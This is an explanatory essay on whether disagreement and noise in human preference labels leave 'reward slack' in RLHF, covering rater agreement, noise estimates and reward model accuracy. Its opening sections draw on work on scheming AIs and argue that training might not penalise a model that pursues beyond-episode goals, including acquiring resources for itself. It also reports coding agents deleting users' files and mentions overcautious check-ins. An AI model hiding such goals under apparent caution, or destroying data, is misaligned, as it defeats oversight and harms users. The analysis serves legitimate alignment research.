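# Disagreement and noise in human preference labels as a source of reward slack

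## What is reward slack, and how could noisy labels create it?

Companies that build AI assistants train them partly on human judgements. A rater reads two answers to the same request and picks the better one. The developer uses many such choices to build an automatic score, then trains the assistant to give answers that score well. This method is called reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. Raters often disagree, and when they split almost evenly between two kinds of answer, the difference in score may be too small for training to make the assistant favour either kind.

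Suppose a user asks an agent, here a language model that can run commands on a computer, to free some disk space. The agent finds a folder that nobody has opened for two years. It can delete the files and report how much space it recovered, or it can compress them into an archive, which frees only part of the space, and ask whether to delete the archive too. Deleting is a decisive answer because it commits to one course, in this case irreversibly. Archiving and asking is an option-preserving answer because the user can still choose to keep or delete the files.

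Real agents face this choice. In the *Addendum to GPT-5.2 System Card* (2025), OpenAI warned that a plain instruction such as "clean the folder" can hide commands that destroy data. In July 2026, eWeek's *OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol Accused of Deleting Files, Production Data* relayed investor Matt Shumer's account of a coding agent that deleted almost every file on a Mac, using a command that erases files permanently instead of moving them to the Trash. Agents can also be too cautious. In *Claude's Constitution*, which describes how Anthropic wants its Claude models to behave, Askell and Carlsmith object both to checking in more than a simple agentic task requires and to taking actions that could cause severe or irreversible harm.

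### From a rater's choice to a reward

A preference label records which of two answers a rater chose, such as the archive in the disk-space request, but usually not how strongly the rater preferred it. Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* describes early work at Anthropic in which raters marked their preference on an eight-point scale, but the developers reduced the marks to "A or B" before training on them. When Meta trained Llama 2, it required a larger score gap for strongly preferred answers. It dropped this requirement for Llama 3 because, as Lambert recounts in *Lecture 2*, the improvements diminished at scale. So a rater who picked deletion with little conviction counts as much as one who strongly objected to the archive. Strength of preference mostly has to enter the data through how often raters pick each answer.

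A label also reflects a comparison of only the two answers shown to the labeler. If both answers delete the folder and differ only in wording, the choice between them gives no information about archiving. According to *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, the source of the rejected answers determines which distinctions can be learned in training, and pairs that are too similar tend to produce noisy labels.

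The developer uses the labels to train a reward model. This is typically a language model with a small extra layer that outputs one number, the score, for each answer. To connect scores with choices, developers usually assume the Bradley–Terry model, a formula from 1952 for how often people choose one item over another. Write Δ for the reward margin, which here is the score of the deleting answer minus the score of the archiving answer. Then

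P(a rater chooses deletion) = 1 / (1 + e^(−Δ))

The margin Δ is the natural logarithm of the odds that a rater picks deletion, so a margin of zero means an even split. Raters pick deletion 52.5% of the time at Δ = 0.1 and 73% of the time at Δ = 1. Negative margins mirror these figures, so at Δ = −1 raters pick the archive 73% of the time. Lambert points out that only the difference between the scores matters, so adding ten points to both answers doesn't change these percentages.

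Training then fits the scores to the labels by minimising the average loss, where the loss for each label is −log of the probability the reward model gave to the rater's choice. Suppose 525 of 1,000 labels on the disk-space pair favour deletion. The average loss is lowest when the margin is ln(525/475), or about 0.1, but learning this margin barely reduces the loss. Scoring the two answers equally gives an average loss of 0.6931, and the best margin gives 0.6919. For a pair whose true margin is 1, learning the margin lowers the loss from 0.6931 to 0.582, an improvement roughly ninety times as large.

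Lambert, in the lecture, calls the Bradley–Terry model "a useful approximation, not a law of nature", and its formula leaves open why choices vary. He describes the observed choices as a noisy reflection of each answer's underlying strength, which suggests one rater who might pick deletion on Monday and the archive on Tuesday. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026), a survey, treats labels as samples from the preferences of a population in which each rater may have their own implicit reward function. Every rater could then be consistent and the labels would still conflict, because some people prefer a tidy disk and others prefer to keep their files. The pooled labels used to train a reward model would show the same 52.5% in both cases.

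The last part is the policy, the model that the developer is training to earn reward, which in the example is the disk-space agent. In the standard process, according to *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), developers first fine-tune a model on examples of good answers, then train a reward model on comparisons between its answers, and then optimise the policy against the reward model. In that last stage, the reward model scores the policy's answers in place of a human. The policy's objective is the average score minus a penalty for drifting too far from the model it started as. In production, teams rarely go through these stages just once, and they keep revising the preference data and the reward models.

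### How far a reward can reach

Suppose the agent deletes the folder in June, a rater compares the two answers that same afternoon, and the user looks for one of the files in November. If training ended in the summer, nothing that happened in November could have affected it. *Scheming AIs* (Carlsmith, 2023), a report on whether AI systems might behave well in training in order to gain power later, uses the term "incentivized episode" for, roughly, the time after an action over which training actively punishes a model for ignoring consequences. A training run that lasts from January to July cannot have an episode longer than six months, and the episode may be far shorter. Carlsmith also warns that a unit that a developer calls an episode, such as one conversation, may not be the span that training actually covers, so one has to look at the details of the training process.

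A beyond-episode goal concerns what happens after the episode ends. In Carlsmith's example, developers train a model to collect gold coins within a ten-minute window, and it ends up with the goal of maximising gold coins over all time. The disk-space agent's goal could be quite benign, such as keeping the user's data recoverable next year. It could also be to have as many resources as possible for itself by then.

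Raters complicate this a little because they can look ahead. A rater may choose the archive because they imagine the user's search in November, and June's reward then reflects a forecast of November. Carlsmith's definition of the episode excludes forecasts and covers only consequences that occur and then influence an update to the model. But the reward for satisfying the forecast arrives within the episode, so a policy that cared only about the episode would still have reason to earn it.

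### Slack

The idea of slack also comes from Carlsmith's report. Carlsmith (2023), in *On "slack" in training (Section 1.5 of "Scheming AIs")*, asks how hard training pushes a model towards the maximum reward, and how much room it leaves for behaviour that earns less. Carlsmith compares training to two kinds of firm. One fires any employee who falls behind on profits, so those who remain are probably fixated on profits. At the other, employees drink martinis at lunch and work on pet projects, and need to make the firm some money only some of the time. If training resembles the strict firm, a model's failure to earn as much reward as it could is a strong reason to think training will not produce that model, but it is a much weaker reason if training resembles the relaxed firm.

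Carlsmith says of the concept, "I don't have a great way of making it much more precise," and adds that it might turn out to be misleading. He suspects that the amount of slack varies with the stage of training. His naive impression is that reinforcement learning leaves more of it than pre-training, the earlier stage in which a model learns to predict text. Developers may be able to reduce slack by training longer and on more data. He leans towards wanting less of it, because developers can then be more confident about what sort of model training will produce.

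Reward slack can at least be quantified for a single pair of answers. Suppose deleting scores 0.1 higher than archiving and asking, but an agent that always archives and asks keeps doing so throughout training. Training has then left reward slack of at least 0.1 on that kind of task.

Slack is different from a gap in the training situations, though the two are easy to confuse. Carlsmith uses the gold coins example again to show the difference. If coins are the only gold things a model meets in training, a model that wants gold things in general gets exactly as much reward as one that wants coins, so no amount of pressure towards maximum reward will favour one over the other. Adding a new situation would help, such as one where gold cupcakes are easier to get than gold coins. Slack concerns models that get less reward in the situations they do meet, for example because they sometimes chase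 red things instead, and still persist through training.

The disk-space agent could keep its habit for either reason. Every folder in training may have held something the user might want, so that archiving always scored best and the developer never saw what the agent does with worthless files. That would be a gap in the training situations, which the developer could fix by adding folders full of junk. The habit involves slack only if training did include junk folders and the agent kept archiving them and asking about them, even though it scored slightly worse for doing so.

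### The caution that needs slack

Much cautious behavior is rewarded within the episode. OpenAI had noticed that its coding models were more likely to attempt destructive actions when they encountered edits by the user. While training GPT-5.2-Codex, it therefore simulated a user who made conflicting edits as the model worked, and rewarded the model for leaving those edits alone. GPT-5.2-Codex scored 0.76 on OpenAI's test of avoiding destructive actions, compared with 0.66 for GPT-5-Codex, though its immediate predecessor had already scored 0.75. Even a policy optimized only for reward within the episode would learn this kind of caution, because it sacrifices no reward and so doesn't depend on slack.

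Two hypothetical folders illustrate the distinction. The first holds the user's own notes, and raters favour archiving by a full unit, so Δ = −1. An agent that archives the notes and asks about them collects the higher reward, whatever its reasons. The second holds old installers that anyone could download again. Raters find the question slightly tiresome and narrowly favour deletion, so Δ = 0.1. An agent that archives the installers and asks about them gives up a tenth of a unit of reward and gets nothing in return before the episode ends. This section concerns only this extra caution, which can bring a benefit only later, if someone turns out to need an old version.

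### The argument in five premises

Noisy labels could give an agent room for the extra caution as follows.

1. A beyond-episode goal favours keeping options open. An agent that cares about next year will usually be better placed to get what it wants if the files still exist then and the decision is still open. (Mathematical results exist on when this holds.)
2. The extra caution costs little reward. Compressing the installers takes seconds and the question takes the user one line to answer, so the cautious answer scores only slightly below the decisive one.
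3. Preference labels are noisy. When several raters judge the same pair, they often choose differently, at rates that researchers have measured.
4. The reward model does not learn differences smaller than the noise. If raters split 52.5 to 47.5 over the installers, the reward model ends up scoring the two answers as equal, or ranks them by accident.
5. What the reward model has not learned exerts no pressure on the policy. The policy never meets the raters. If the scores are equal, no update pushes the agent away from the archive.

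An agent could therefore act on a beyond-episode goal by being more careful than its reward requires, and training would not penalise the goal.

The argument is a reconstruction. Carlsmith supplies the notion of slack and the observation that training penalises a beyond-episode goal only to the extent that it sacrifices reward within the episode. A model that behaves well in training as a means to later power has to spend some computation, perhaps 0.1% of what it has, on working out that plan. Carlsmith doubts that training is always sensitive to a difference that small, which could easily be "in the noise". But he has in mind noise from things like how much scratch space the developer gives the model and how early training stops, and his discussion of slack does not include disagreement between raters. Premises 3 and 4 start from the statistics of preference data, where the usual concern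 is wasted labelling money and a poor reward model. The argument links this concern to the one about long-range goals, and that link needs examining.

The conclusion is also only that a penalty is missing, which gives no reason to expect training to produce a beyond-episode goal in the first place. Carlsmith makes a similar point against people who hope that slack will let a model turn out better than its reward signal, asking why, even if training permits a departure from maximum reward, they should expect it to lead to the particular goals they have in mind.

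## How often do human raters agree, and how much of their disagreement is error?

Researchers can test the third premise, that preference labels are noisy, by giving the same pair of answers to several raters and measuring how often they choose the same one. Agreement is usually between 60% and 80%. It is harder to find out how much of the disagreement is error, because raters can produce the same conflicting labels whether they misread an answer, found the two about equally good, or prefer shorter answers. These causes don't all obscure a small preference in the same way.

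### Percent agreement and kappa

The agreement rate, A, is the share of pairs on which two raters choose the same answer. Suppose Ana and Ben each judge 100 disk-space requests, choosing between deletion and the archive, and they match on 70. Then A = 70%, which sounds respectable until one remembers that two people tossing coins would match on about 50. Cohen's kappa, a statistic from 1960, corrects for this:

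κ = (A − C) / (1 − C)

Here C is the agreement expected by chance, given how often each rater picks each option. Kappa is 0 when raters match only as often as expected by chance, and 1 when they always match. If Ana and Ben each pick deletion half the time, C = 0.5² + 0.5² = 0.5 and κ = 0.4. If each picks deletion 80 times out of 100, C = 0.8² + 0.2² = 0.68, and the same 70 matches give a kappa of only 0.06.

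That low figure should be read with care, because kappa counts agreement that comes from a shared leaning as chance, and Ana and Ben may both favour deletion for good reason. Most preference studies avoid this problem by shuffling the order of the two answers and counting agreement on "first" or "second", which puts C close to 0.5 and makes kappa about 2A − 1. Kraus and Kroll (2025), in *Maximizing Signal in Human-Model Preference Alignment*, advise researchers to use kappa, or a related measure for larger groups of raters, instead of percent agreement. Correcting for chance matters most when studies offer raters different numbers of options.

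### Measurements since 2019

In an early OpenAI project, *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues, 2019), people picked the best of four texts, which were either continuations of a book excerpt or summaries of a Reddit post. The researchers agreed with each other about 60% of the time, where guessing would give 25%. After correcting for chance, that is a kappa of 0.47, roughly what 73% agreement gives with two options. They agreed with the labelers they had hired on only 38% of the continuations and 46% of the summaries, for kappas of 0.17 and 0.28. They noted that such questions have no unambiguous right answer, especially when the texts are similar, and that much of their training data consisted of similar texts because the same policy had written them.

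A year later, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) put much more work into their labelers for *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, giving them detailed instructions and regular feedback and answering their questions in a shared chat room. Labelers then agreed with the researchers 77% of the time (±2 points), while the researchers agreed with each other 73% of the time (±4 points). For InstructGPT, its 2022 model for following instructions, OpenAI screened about 40 contractors for sensitivity to different groups' preferences and for skill at spotting harmful text. These contractors agreed with each other 72.6% of the time, compared with 77.3% for a separate, unscreened group, so the screening did not produce more agreement.

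Other developers measured lower agreement. Anthropic found in 2022 that its researchers and crowdworkers agreed about 63% of the time. In the 2023 project Safe RLHF, crowdworkers agreed 61.65% of the time when they gave a single overall preference. They agreed more when they judged helpfulness and safety separately, so some of the disagreement must have been about how to weigh helpfulness against safety.

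*Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation* (Lv, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) collected expert judgments on 5,651 pairs of long reports that AI systems wrote after searching the web. Three experts from a pool of 16 judged each pair. All had at least a master's degree and, before starting, had to match agreed answers on at least 80% of a set of practice pairs. The researchers asked them to read both reports in full, encouraged them to spend 10 to 15 minutes per pair, and flagged any judgment that took less than three minutes. Two experts still agreed only 71.4% of the time, for a kappa of 0.428. Kappa ranged from 0.503 (about 75% agreement) on law and regulation to 0.348 (about 67%) on the arts.

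So all this extra care produced no more agreement than Stiennon and colleagues had among themselves in 2020. But Lv and colleagues had also deliberately made the task harder. They filtered out weak reports and kept the two best for each question, because a model learns little from a pair with an obvious winner. They also required experts to choose a winner, because borderline pairs had become the noisiest part of the data in pilot studies that allowed ties.

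An agreement rate therefore depends on the pairs being compared as well as on the raters, and a fairly high average can include pairs on which raters agree about as often as they would by chance. In the disk-space example, where 52.5% of raters prefer deletion, two raters would agree 0.525² + 0.475² = 50.1% of the time.

### From agreement to an error rate

To turn agreement into an amount of error, one has to assume something about where disagreement comes from. The simplest assumption is that every pair has a right answer, and that each rater independently picks the wrong one with the same probability ε, the label noise rate. Two raters agree when both are right or both are wrong:

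A = (1 − ε)² + ε²

Rearranging gives 2A − 1 = (1 − 2ε)², and so

ε = (1 − √(2A − 1)) / 2

*Structured Credal Learning* (Venkatesh, Hüllermeier and colleagues, 2026), a theoretical paper on learning from conflicting labels, gives the general version, in which raters with error rates ε₁ and ε₂ disagree at a rate of ε₁ + ε₂ − 2ε₁ε₂. When both raters have the same error rate ε, this reduces to 2ε(1 − ε). Under that assumption, 73% agreement implies an error rate of about 16% per rater, and 63% agreement implies about 25%. The error rate is lower than the disagreement rate because a mistake by either rater can cause a disagreement.

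| Who agreed with whom | Agreement | Kappa | ε if all disagreement is error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ziegler and colleagues: researchers with each other, four options | 60% | 0.47 | (formula needs two options) |
| Stiennon and colleagues: researchers with each other | 73% | 0.46 | 16% |
| Stiennon and colleagues: labelers with researchers | 77% | 0.54 | 13% |
| InstructGPT: screened labelers | 72.6% | 0.45 | 16% |
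| InstructGPT: unscreened labelers | 77.3% | 0.55 | 13% |
| Anthropic, 2022: researchers with crowdworkers | 63% | 0.26 | 25% |
| Safe RLHF: crowdworkers, one overall preference | 61.65% | 0.23 | 26% |
| Lv and colleagues: experts with each other | 71.4% | 0.43 | 17% |

Apart from the last row, the kappas for two options assume chance agreement of 50%.

If the disagreement is independent error, the conversion implies that a judge who was always right would match a single expert 83% of the time. The same judge would match the majority of three experts 92% of the time, because at least two of the three would have to be wrong on the same comparison to produce a wrong majority. Lv and colleagues follow a common reading in treating their 71.4% agreement rate as a practical upper bound on how well any model trained on the labels could predict them, but that bound would then be too low.

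Both assumptions behind the formula are doubtful. Raters surely make more mistakes on hard pairs than on easy ones. They may also agree because they made the same mistake, which raises A and makes the labels look more accurate than they are.

### The same agreement without any errors

A more serious difficulty is that 73% agreement is just as compatible with no errors at all.

Suppose raters read carefully and report honestly, but every pair is close enough for the choice to go either way. If 84% of choices favour one answer and 16% the other, two raters agree 0.84² + 0.16² = 73% of the time. The formula is the same as before, but the 16% are now honest reports of a preference that varies, and the reward margin is about 1.65. That margin is too large to call a tie, but a mix of clear and tied pairs can produce the same agreement rate. If 46% of pairs have an obvious winner and 54% are exact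 ties, raters agree on all of the former and half of the latter, which again makes 73%.

Or suppose that raters make no mistakes and find no pair close, but fall into two equally large camps. The camps agree on 46% of pairs and hold opposite views on the other 54%. Two raters picked at random come from different camps half the time, so they disagree on 27% of pairs and agree on 73%.

Adding a third rater doesn't help identify the cause of disagreement. When three people choose between two answers, either all three agree or exactly one of the three possible pairings does, so if two raters agree at rate A, all three agree on (3A − 1)/2 of comparisons, whatever the cause. The formula gives 57.1% for Lv and colleagues, who reported 57.8%. A fourth rater would help a little. With A at 73%, raters would split two against two on 11% of comparisons if the error rate were the same on all of them,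 and on 20% if some had an obvious winner and the rest were ties. But two camps of raters with firm, opposing opinions would also produce 20%, so even four raters could not separate ties from firm differences of opinion.

### Asking the same person twice

Asking raters to judge the same pair of responses more than once can help separate firm differences in preference from random errors and close calls. Raters with firm, opposing preferences would repeat their choices every time, while raters who make random errors, or who find the two responses about equally good, will contradict themselves about as often as they contradict each other.

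*Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), a study of whether chatbot users like answers that draw on stored facts about them, includes a small test of whether raters repeat their own judgments. Participants compared pairs of answers to questions from their own ChatGPT history, where one answer used their personal information and the other did not. Three days later, ten of them judged the same pairs again without seeing their earlier choices. They preferred the same answer in 51 of 75 comparisons (68.0%). They repeated 34 of 46 choices (73.9%) when they had first called an answer "much better", and 17 of 29 (58.6%) when they had called it "slightly better".

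Differences between people can't explain the inconsistency, since each person was judging answers to their own questions. The researchers had also selected the pairs where personal information made the most substantial difference, so the answers weren't trivially similar. Taken at face value, 68% repetition implies a noise rate of 20%. That probably overstates outright reversals, because the scale had a middle option, and a rater who moved to "about the same" the second time seems to count as not having repeated the choice. With only 75 comparisons, the margin of error on the overall figure is about 11 points either way, even ignoring that they came from only ten people. The gap between strong and slight preferences could easily be chance.

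Still, the direction is what one would expect, so the researchers trained and tested their reward model only on the 291 pairs with a strong preference. That would have excluded most preferences as weak as the one for deleting old installers.

People also contradict themselves when rating single answers. In *Position*, which argues that many labels do not record preferences at all, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) searched two datasets for cases where one person had scored nearly the same thing more than once. In PRISM, a collection of people's ratings of chatbot answers, the scores differed by at least 15 points on a 100-point scale in 136 of 683 such cases. One person gave the exchange "Hello" and "Hi there! How can I help you today?" scores of 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions.

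Ghafouri and colleagues then classified the 44 inconsistent cases in which the text was identical. They judged that in 25 the content gave no basis for a preference, as with the greeting. In 14, the rater seemed to have formed an opinion on the spot from whatever consideration came to mind. One rater scored a neutral answer about whether Kanye is a good role model at 87 and at 54, perhaps because it looked balanced one day and evasive the other. Only one case looked like a real opinion that had not yet settled. Because these cases were all inconsistent, the counts don't measure how common such answers are in the data as a whole.

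### Why published noise estimates run from 1% to 48%

Some researchers try to estimate label noise without a second opinion. Pan, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference*, did so for five public datasets:

| Dataset | Source of the labels | Estimated noise |
|---|---|---|
| PKU-SafeRLHF | humans and a language model | 1.44% |
| HelpSteer | humans | 3.58% |
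| UltraFeedback | a language model | 6.09% |
| HH-RLHF | humans | 38.97% |
| SHP | humans | 47.77% |

They used Cleanlab, an open-source tool for finding likely label errors. A classifier learns to predict labels from the rest of the data, and the tool flags a label when the classifier predicts a different one with enough confidence. The estimated noise is the share of labels flagged. It therefore measures how far the labels depart from what a classifier can predict, which depends heavily on what the labels record.

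For their experiments on the three datasets with low estimates, Pan and colleagues used scores for single answers, such as helpfulness from 0 to 4 or severity of harm from 0 to 3, rather than choices between answers. They split the scores at the median into a "high" and a "low" group. A classifier can often predict from the text alone whether an answer is severely harmful, so it will assign a low probability to few of the labels.

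HH-RLHF consists of Anthropic's comparisons, and SHP infers preferences from votes on Reddit comments. Pan and colleagues list 321,600 items for HH-RLHF, exactly twice the 160,800 comparisons in its public training set, which suggests that they split each comparison into one "good" and one "bad" answer. If so, a high estimate is unsurprising, because a mediocre answer is labeled "good" when the rater compared it with a terrible one and "bad" when the rater compared it with an excellent one. A classifier given only the mediocre answer can't tell which label it received. If the classifier did no better than chance, the tool would flag about half of the labels, even if no one had made a mistake.

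The agreement formula gives a rough check on these noise rates. If 39% of the HH-RLHF labels were random errors, two raters would agree only 52% of the time, but Anthropic measured about 63%. A 48% noise rate in the SHP labels would mean 50.1% agreement, so the labels would contain almost no information. A rate of 1.44% would mean 97% agreement, far above any measured for pairwise choices, though severity is easier to score than overall preference is to judge.

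The method also has two problems that matter for small preferences. It can flag a sincere minority taste as noise because most similar answers have a different label. And if all raters share a bias, the classifier learns it and doesn't flag it. The range from 1% to 48% is therefore better evidence of how predictable the five sets of labels are than of how often people choose the answer they don't prefer.

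### Slips, close calls, opinions and bias

Raters can disagree because of slips, near-ties, real differences of opinion or systematic bias. For a developer who wants to detect a small preference, the important difference between these sources is how the effect of each changes as more labels are collected.

**Slips** are mistakes about the answers themselves, such as overlooking a false claim or clicking the wrong button. One PRISM rater gave an answer that merely repeated the question 47 points on one occasion and 1 point on another. The best evidence on how many disagreements involve slips comes from *Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025). *Diverging Preferences* examined individual raters' labels in two datasets of real user requests, MultiPref and HelpSteer2, and looked for the causes of disagreement in a sample of pairs from each, often finding more than one. An error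 in at least one of the answers played a part in 14% of the disagreements in MultiPref and 24% in HelpSteer2. These figures don't count slips directly, because two raters can both notice an error and disagree about how much it matters.

Independent slips don't change which answer wins. If a share p of raters prefers deletion and each rater slips with probability ε, the share of labels for deletion is ε + (1 − 2ε)p. With p = 52.5% and a noise rate of 16%, deletion gets 51.7% of the labels, and the reward margin shrinks from 0.1 to 0.068. With a noise rate of 25%, it shrinks to 0.05. The preference is weaker, but enough labels would still reveal it. Independent slips alone are therefore not enough to establish the fourth premise, that the reward model fails to learn small differences. The labels must also be too few or the reward model too crude.

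**Near-ties** are pairs on which a rater has only a weak preference, or none. Zhang and colleagues found diverging preferences in 39% of MultiPref pairs and 24% of HelpSteer2 pairs, but they left out pairs where every rater expressed only a slight preference or a tie, so their figures understate how common disagreements over near-ties are. Labels on near-ties contain no mistake to correct. If raters pick deletion 52.5% of the time because they barely prefer it, the average of many labels converges on 52.5%, which is the right answer. If they have no preference, as with the greeting in PRISM, the average converges on an even split.

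A developer who drops slight preferences when cleaning the data loses this information. Taking a majority vote preserves it and even helps somewhat. If three raters judge each copy of the installers request and each has a 52.5% chance of picking deletion, the majority picks deletion 53.7% of the time, which raises the margin from 0.1 to 0.15.

**Differences of opinion** are stable and would remain however carefully raters read. Zhang and colleagues identify them as the main source of disagreement. They found that factors such as length, complexity or an unclear request influenced over 75% of disagreements. In MultiPref and HelpSteer2 respectively, length played a part in 38% and 44% of disagreements, formatting in 20% and 32%, and an unclear request in 20% and 22%. The disk-space case is similar to an unclear request, since one rater may read "free some space" as permission to delete and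 another as a reason to ask. In 11% of all MultiPref pairs and 15% of all HelpSteer2 pairs, raters had strong preferences for opposite responses, which is hard to explain by near-ties.

This finding is in tension with the three-day retest, in which people repeated their own choices no more often than strangers usually agree. If most disagreement came from firm differences in taste, people should repeat themselves much more often than that. The two findings can be partly reconciled, because Zhang and colleagues inferred causes by reading the answers, without asking any rater again, and a person's taste for long answers may change from day to day. The retest is also too small to settle much. A better test would have several raters judge the same pairs twice, but none of these pairwise studies did that.

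Averaging labels measures how common each opinion is among the raters, and collecting more labels makes that measurement more precise without removing the disagreement. Venkatesh and colleagues show formally that the part of a learner's possible error that comes from disagreement between labelers does not shrink with more data from the same process. If the raters are mostly programmers with tidy disks, the reward model will learn their preference, and a different pool might reverse a margin as small as 0.1. Majority voting makes this worse because it hides the disagreement. If the same three raters judge every junk folder and two of them always prefer deletion, the vote records a unanimous preference that never existed. Zhang and colleagues found that standard reward models favoured one answer about as decisively on pairs that split the raters as on pairs where raters agreed.

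**Systematic bias** pushes many raters in the same direction, away from the judgment they would make on reflection or the one the developer wants. In an early example from Ziegler and colleagues, some labelers seem to have quickly checked a summary's accuracy by looking for sentences copied from the source. The trained policy became what the researchers called a "smart copier", and the labelers preferred its summaries even to human-written ones.

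Ghafouri and colleagues report that in PluriHarms, where people rate how harmful a request is, less consistent raters gave scores about 13 points lower on a 100-point scale. Removing the most inconsistent raters changed the majority verdict on 18.6% of the requests. Part of this may be an effect of the scale, since someone who answers at random will average about 50 and will look lenient wherever careful raters give high scores. Wording also affected scores. One rater gave 100 to a request for help overriding a reactor's safety controls and 0 to a differently worded request that meant nearly the same thing. Such an effect averages out if every rater sees different wording, but it can bias all the raters in the same direction when they compare the same two texts.

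High agreement between raters does not rule out bias. Kraus and Kroll retell the story of researchers who sorted television programmes by violence, using rules strict enough to make the raters agree. The raters agreed, but they put *America's Funniest Home Videos* in the same category as the crime series *Walker, Texas Ranger*.

When the margin is small, a slight bias can decide the result. Suppose that 51% of raters would prefer the archive if they thought it over, but that reports of a finished deletion are shorter and hurried raters lean towards short answers. If this moves 3.5% of the choices, deletion gets 52.5% of the labels. Collecting a million more labels would only make the developer more confident in a margin of 0.1 in favour of the wrong answer.

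## How well do reward models predict human choices they were not trained on?

If reward models fail to learn small differences, as the fourth premise holds, they should be bad at predicting human choices between similar answers. Developers can check this because they usually set aside some labeled answer pairs before training. After training, the reward model scores both answers in each of these pairs. The held-out accuracy is the share of pairs in which the answer the rater chose gets the higher score. Random scores would give 50%.

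Accuracy is hard to interpret for close pairs, because even a well-trained reward model should score just above chance on them. Raters choose to delete the old installers 52.5% of the time, so a reward model that had learned this margin perfectly would be only 52.5% accurate on such requests, compared with 50% for one that had learned nothing.

### Accuracy falls as the answers get closer

*Llama 2* (Touvron, Martin and colleagues, 2023) provides the most direct published evidence on this question. Meta's raters wrote a prompt, chose between two answers even when unsure, and marked their choice as "significantly better", "better", "slightly better" or "negligibly better / unsure". Meta collected over a million comparisons in weekly batches, held out 1,000 from each batch for testing, and trained one reward model for helpfulness and another for safety. The table gives the helpfulness model's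 accuracy on helpfulness pairs and the safety model's accuracy on safety pairs.

| Rater's mark | Safety model | Implied margin | Helpfulness model | Implied margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Significantly better | 94.3% | 2.8 | 80.7% | 1.4 |
| Better | 76.3% | 1.2 | 67.5% | 0.73 |
| Slightly better | 65.7% | 0.65 | 60.9% | 0.44 |
| Negligibly better / unsure | 55.3% | 0.21 | 54.7% | 0.19 |
| All pairs | 64.5% | | 63.2% | |

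The implied margins come from the Bradley–Terry formula, not from Meta, and assume that all the pairs in a row are equally close and that the reward model always scores the more popular answer higher. Under those assumptions, the preference for deleting the installers (Δ = 0.1) is about half as strong as the typical preference in the lowest row.

Close pairs were common in these data. The safety model was less accurate overall than on "slightly better" pairs, which is only possible if more than a tenth of the safety pairs were in the lowest row. Touvron and colleagues expected accuracy to fall on similar answers because raters are subjective and rely on nuanced details, and they noted that raters also agree less on such pairs. They wrote that accuracy on the more distinct pairs matters most for improving the assistant. That priority is sensible for a developer, but it gives little reason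 to improve accuracy in the lowest row.

Accuracy also depends on whether raters judged the same quality in the test data as in the training data. Even on helpfulness pairs where the rater had marked one answer as significantly better, the safety model was only 64.6% accurate.

### Newer scores on human choices

In *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF*, Frick, Li and colleagues (2024) tested how well reward models predict 16,038 votes cast by 6,120 people on Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare answers from two anonymous models. They chose comparisons between strong models because they expected the answers to be hard to tell apart. An ensemble of language models acting as judges was the most accurate, at 68.6%, and the best conventional reward model reached 66.6%.

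A more recent reward model does better. *DualEval* (Li, Huang and colleagues, 2026) describes one that the company behind the website built for its own use and trained on over five million human comparisons. On votes held out from training, its accuracy was 74.2% for general everyday prompts, 73.9% for coding, 71.5% for questions needing specialist knowledge, and 87.5% for mathematics. A public reward model was 59.6% accurate on the general prompts. The two reward models' rankings of the same 18 language models on such prompts had a correlation of only 0.25.

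The rise from 68.6% to 74.2% probably reflects some progress, but the two tests used different votes, so the size of the improvement is uncertain. Both tests also excluded tie votes, which removed many of the pairs on which people had little or no preference. This makes both averages less informative about cases like the installers.

Expert judgments of long reports seem harder to predict. Lv and colleagues trained a model to write grading criteria for each question and had a second model apply them. This method predicted the experts' choices on 65.7% of held-out pairs, while the experts agreed with each other 71.4% of the time. GPT-5 reached 59.9% by comparing the two reports directly, and a fixed set of general criteria did no better than chance, at 48.8%.

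*Personalized RewardBench* (2026) tests whether a reward model can pick the answer that suits a particular user. The best frontier model, Gemini 3 Flash, scored below 76% in every domain. An oracle judge, presumably given each user's criteria, was nearly perfect, so careless labels can't account for most of the shortfall. Larger models weren't reliably better. One reward model's 20-billion-parameter version scored below its 7-billion-parameter version in all three domains.

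### Tests with a correct answer

Some well-known scores for reward models measure how often the model picks a correct answer or detects a failed task, rather than how well it predicts human preference. Differences of taste don't limit these scores, so a perfect judge could reach 100%.

In *RewardBench 2*, Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025) gave reward models four answers to each prompt, usually one right and three wrong, so guessing would score 25%. The best model at release averaged 77.2%. This score can't be compared directly with accuracy on pairs, which could be anywhere from 77% to 92% for the same model, because on each prompt it failed, it may have scored only one wrong answer above the right one, or all three.

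One part of the benchmark tests near-ties with questions that have several equally good answers, such as "Name a color of the rainbow". It penalises reward models that strongly favour one right answer over another. The leading models scored between about 61 and 88 out of 100 on this part. But the penalty applies only when the gap between the best- and worst-scored right answers is larger than the gap between right and wrong answers. A reward model could consistently score "red" a full unit above "green" without penalty if it scored wrong answers low enough.

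*OSReward* (Sun, Cheng et al., 2026) compared 27 models' judgments with human labels on 1,019 recorded runs of agents that operate computers. Three annotators labeled each run a success or a failure, and two senior reviewers settled disagreements. Claude Opus 4.8 was the most accurate model, at 89.7%. On 284 hard runs, most of which had divided the annotators, its accuracy fell to 69.7%, about what a judge would score by calling every run a failure. Most of the models' errors were accepting unfinished tasks as done.

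Such a verdict may not reflect the disk-space agent's choice, because deleting the installers and archiving them both free some space, and a judge could call either run successful. Sun and colleagues also asked the judges to rate how well the actions in a successful run matched the user's intent, which is closer to the difference between deleting and archiving. The best judge scored 58.7% on this task, compared with 50% for giving every run the same rating. A judge that is right about success nine times out of ten can therefore still be poor at comparing two successful runs.

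Frick and colleagues used nine reward models to train nine copies of the same language model, then collected 12,190 votes on the results. A reward model's accuracy on human votes was the best predictor of how much people liked the model trained with it, ahead of its correctness scores.

### Does agreement between raters cap accuracy?

In general, a model can predict raters better than raters predict each other, though there is a special case in which it cannot. People often assume that it never can, and Lv and colleagues rely on this assumption when they conclude that their model's remaining errors come largely from ambiguous pairs.

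Suppose a share p of raters prefers the more popular answer in a pair. Two raters agree at rate p² + (1 − p)². The best possible predictor always names the more popular answer, and so matches a single rater with probability p. The predictor's advantage over a second rater is

p − [p² + (1 − p)²] = (1 − p)(2p − 1)

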